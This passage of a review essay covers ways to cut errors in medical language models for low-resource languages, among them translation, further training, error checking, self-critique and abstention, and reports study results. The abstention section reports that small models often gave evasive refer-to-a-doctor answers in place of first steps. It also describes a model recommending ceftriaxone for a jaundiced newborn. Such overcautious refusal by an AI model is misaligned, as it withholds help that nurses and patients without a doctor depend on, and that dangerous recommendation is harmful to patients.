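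Drug names are easier to protect from translation errors than negations, because software can look them up. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes a system that takes Swedish drug names from an official register and lets the model change only the words around them. This requires a register in the patient's language. The system also instructs the translating model to preserve every negation, number and unit, but a model can fail to follow the instruction, and losing one "not" can reverse a warning.

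Developers often check a translation by translating it back into English and comparing the result with the original. This check can miss words left in English, which a patient may not understand, because they still match the original.

Each translation also takes time. Ren's system took a median of 43 seconds to answer on a high-end tablet's standard processor, before the revised prompt made its answers longer. Translating the question and the answer on the same device would add two steps, and cheaper devices are slower.

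### Training on more medical and local text

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2024) compiled the 25.5-billion-token medical collection in six languages for *Towards building multilingual language model for medicine*. They continued the pretraining of Llama 3 8B on it, then fine-tuned the model on exam questions. The model averaged 67.75% on new questions, compared with 62.79% for a copy that was only fine-tuned. The Japanese score rose the most, from 48% to 62%, while the English score rose from 64% to 66%. Russian had the smallest share of the text, at 7%, or about 1.8 billion tokens. The collection includes no African or South Asian language, and few of those languages could supply even that much medical text.

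Developers can try to make up for scarce data by translating English material. In *Labadain-MedQA*, de Jesus and Nunes (2026) did this for Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate 39,077 medical questions and answers, about 2.6 million Tetun words, and fine-tuned six models on them. They tested the models on 325 US licensing questions that Gemini had also translated, but compared only Gemma 4 12B with its original version. They tested Gemma at its usual precision and in a compressed form, which stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 so that the model fits on cheaper hardware.

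| Gemma 4 12B | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual precision | 55.2% | 60.9% |
| Compressed | 48.6% | 53.9% |

Fine-tuning added 17 or 18 correct answers, but compression removed slightly more, so the compressed, fine-tuned model did worse than the original at its usual precision. In Ren's English-language tests, compressing a smaller Gemma model made almost no difference. Compression may do more damage in languages that are less common in a model's training data, but the models and tasks differed too much to be sure.

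The gain in Tetun may partly reflect familiarity with Gemini's translation style, since Gemini translated both the training and test questions. Two health professionals who didn't know which translations were human rated the medical accuracy of Gemini's translations at 4.18 out of 5 and a human translator's at 4.53. Nobody trained a model on human translations for comparison, so the effect of Gemini's mistakes is unknown. The smaller Llama models still scored near chance after fine-tuning.

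Fine-tuning on African languages has also had uneven results. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on general text in 31 of these languages and scored its translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with reference translations. Scores rose by more than 40 points in Hausa, Swahili and Sesotho. The model nearly matched Google in Swahili (72 against 76) but fell far short in Kinyarwanda (25 against 70). The language of the training text matters, since medical fine-tuning, probably in English, did not help in Hausa in the tests by Gabriel and colleagues.

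Translated textbooks also don't teach a model how patients speak. *KinyaMed* (2026) found almost no Kinyarwanda text in a patient's voice. The most useful medical resource its developers found was the Rwandan study's collection of questions, which came from health workers rather than patients, so they wrote their own examples.

Training on a small collection also makes a model more likely to copy its training text. The Tetun project trained on each question and answer three times, and copying had risen substantially by about that point in the Yale experiment on hospital records. Repeating examples to reduce invention would make copying worse. A model trained on public exam material would mainly risk reproducing translation mistakes, but one trained on a clinic's records could also reveal private details. De Jesus and Nunes didn't measure copying, so a gain of 5 or 6 points in accuracy doesn't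 show that this method would be safe for patient records.

### Using models and experts to detect errors

A second model can check an answer before a patient sees it. In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues tested this on answers to 2,077 English health questions. They had GPT-3.5 write three-quarters of the answers with deliberate hallucinations, then had GPT-4, medical experts and laypeople try to identify the hallucinated answers. They measured performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing hallucinated and sound answers and has a maximum of 1. On the largest set of questions, GPT-4 scored 0.57, laypeople 0.65 and experts 0.79.

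The team then gave GPT-4 the experts' explanations of their decisions. Its score on the same questions rose to 0.64, and the average gain across all three sets was 6.3 percentage points. But the published figures for the largest set imply that GPT-4 had mostly become more likely to flag any answer, sound or not. Without the explanations, it caught about 47% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged about 13% of the sound ones. With them, it caught nearly all the hallucinated answers but wrongly flagged about 73% of the sound ones. The method also saves little work, because an expert who explains what is wrong with an answer has already checked it.

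In *Med-HEAL*, Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) had models check their own answers instead. Each model answered questions about American discharge notes, then looked for a mistake in each answer. If it found one, it rewrote the answer using a similar example, and kept the new version only if it judged that version no worse than the original. The table shows accuracy on 962 questions.

| Model | First answer | After self-critique |
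|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 76.9% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.1% | 94.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| BioMistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% |

The first three gains were statistically significant. Showing the models similar examples without self-critique brought little or no improvement. BioMistral, the weakest model, often failed to follow the instruction to criticize its answer and produced unrelated medical text. Self-critique therefore helps least in clinics that have only a weak model. It is also better suited to records than to rare facts, because the model can reread the note but can't look up a fact missing from its training data.

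GPT-4o judged these answers, and Liao and colleagues corrected its scores for its own mistakes:

true accuracy = (observed accuracy − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of right answers that the judge, GPT-4o, accepts (95.4%), and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts (15.4%). If the judge accepts 80% of a model's answers, the corrected accuracy is (0.80 − 0.154) / (0.954 − 0.154), or about 81%. But the estimate of f is based on only 13 wrong answers, 2 of which the judge accepted. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 45%, so the corrected percentages are uncertain too.

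Even in English, results can depend heavily on the judge's standard. Ren gave Gemma 4 the right guideline passages and measured how often its answers contradicted them or went beyond them. The rate was 3.3% when GPT-5 reviewed only the answers that a detection program had flagged, and 23.1% when GPT-5 also checked a sample of the answers the program had passed. Ren prefers the lower figure because many of the extra cases were medically sound details missing from the three passages. The higher figure is still relevant for a system that is supposed to answer only from guidelines. *Artificial intelligence-driven clinical guideline recommendations in maternal care* tested retrieval on Colombian guidelines, and two judges disagreed about which model was most faithful to its sources.

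The little direct evidence on judges in low-resource languages suggests that they perform worse. In Jin and colleagues' early study, experts agreed with GPT-3.5's ratings less often in Hindi than in English. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) tested language models on a related task, estimating traits such as health literacy and anxiety from what people wrote. The models scored at least 20–30% lower than an older model did on similar English texts, and simple regression did about as well as they did. It may also be hard to find a standard to check judges against. When two experts rated the accuracy of Yoruba translations as poor, middling or good, they agreed on only 53%, compared with 100% for Swahili.

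### Holding back uncertain answers

A system can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, provided it has a usable measure of uncertainty. Ren tested the similarity between the question and the retrieved passages as such a measure. It ranked a relevant passage above an irrelevant one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A strict cutoff discarded three-quarters of the best passages, and most of the passages it kept still weren't good enough. In a test with another small model, Gemma 3n, similarity was no better than guessing at predicting whether retrieval would improve an answer.

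Another measure is to ask the model the same question several times and compare its answers. If it gives a different drug dose each time, the dose is probably a guess. Ren suggests this approach but hasn't built it. It would miss errors that a model makes consistently, such as overlooking a rare condition in favour of a common one or following an outdated guideline.

Changing the prompt can shift a model's answers between caution and usefulness. The original prompt often led Gemma 4 to tell nurses to consult a doctor instead of giving first steps. Ren's revised prompt asked for specific treatment before a referral. The table shows its effect on two small models with retrieval.

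| Model and prompt | Evasive answers | Key facts given | Potentially harmful | Flagged as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, original | 32.7% | 13.9% | 12.8% | 0 of 312 |
| Gemma 4, revised | 3.2% | 27.9% | 15.7% | 1 of 312 |
| Gemma 3n, original | 1.9% | 29.7% | 24.4% | 4 of 312 |
| Gemma 3n, revised | 0.6% | 35.1% | 31.4% | 11 of 312 |

In one of the dangerous answers, Gemma 3n recommended ceftriaxone for a newborn with jaundice, although the drug can worsen jaundice enough to damage the brain. A second model rated the one flag against Gemma 4 a false alarm, but no clinician has reviewed these ratings. When Ren gave Gemma 4 the right passages, the revised prompt reduced the refusals flagged by the detection program from 27 to 7 but increased unsupported additions, a form of hallucination, from 28 to 55, out of 2,989 answers. Test scores that reward abstaining would push developers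 to make models refuse more often, but a model that always referred the patient would be useless where there is no doctor.

### Which errors each remedy reduces

| Remedy | Hallucination | Parroting | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Can supply rare or local facts | Can spread errors in the documents | Can fill gaps in knowledge about a group |
| Translation | Helps if the knowledge is stored in English | Reduced yielding to users in one test | Narrows language gaps but can hide the patient's location |
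| Further training | Raises accuracy modestly | Increases memorization, though examples of refusals reduce echoing | Mainly helps the languages and groups included |
| Self-critique | Corrects some errors about records | Not tested | Not tested |
| Abstention | Removes some false answers | Can stop a false claim from being repeated | Can deny answers to poorly documented groups |

When data are scarcer for some diseases than for others, abstention can create bias in who gets help. Suppose a system answers only when it is at least 75% sure, and so answers 90% of questions about common diseases but 40% of those about a disease found mainly in one district. Applying the same cutoff to everyone may prevent many false answers, but people in that district get far less help. They would need another source of advice, such as a clinician they can call.

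Translation can introduce bias by removing a clue about where the patient lives. In Wong's test, Gemini appeared to infer the patient's country from the language of the question. If a system translates a Hindi question into English, the model could therefore give advice meant for an American patient. Stating the patient's country in the prompt would reduce this risk.

Few experiments have measured bias before and after a remedy. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, retrieving guidelines made GPT-4 almost equally accurate on exam questions about different ethnic groups, but it didn't consistently narrow the racial gaps in predictions from hospital records. A developer who adds retrieval to reduce hallucination would therefore have to test separately whether patients get equal treatment.
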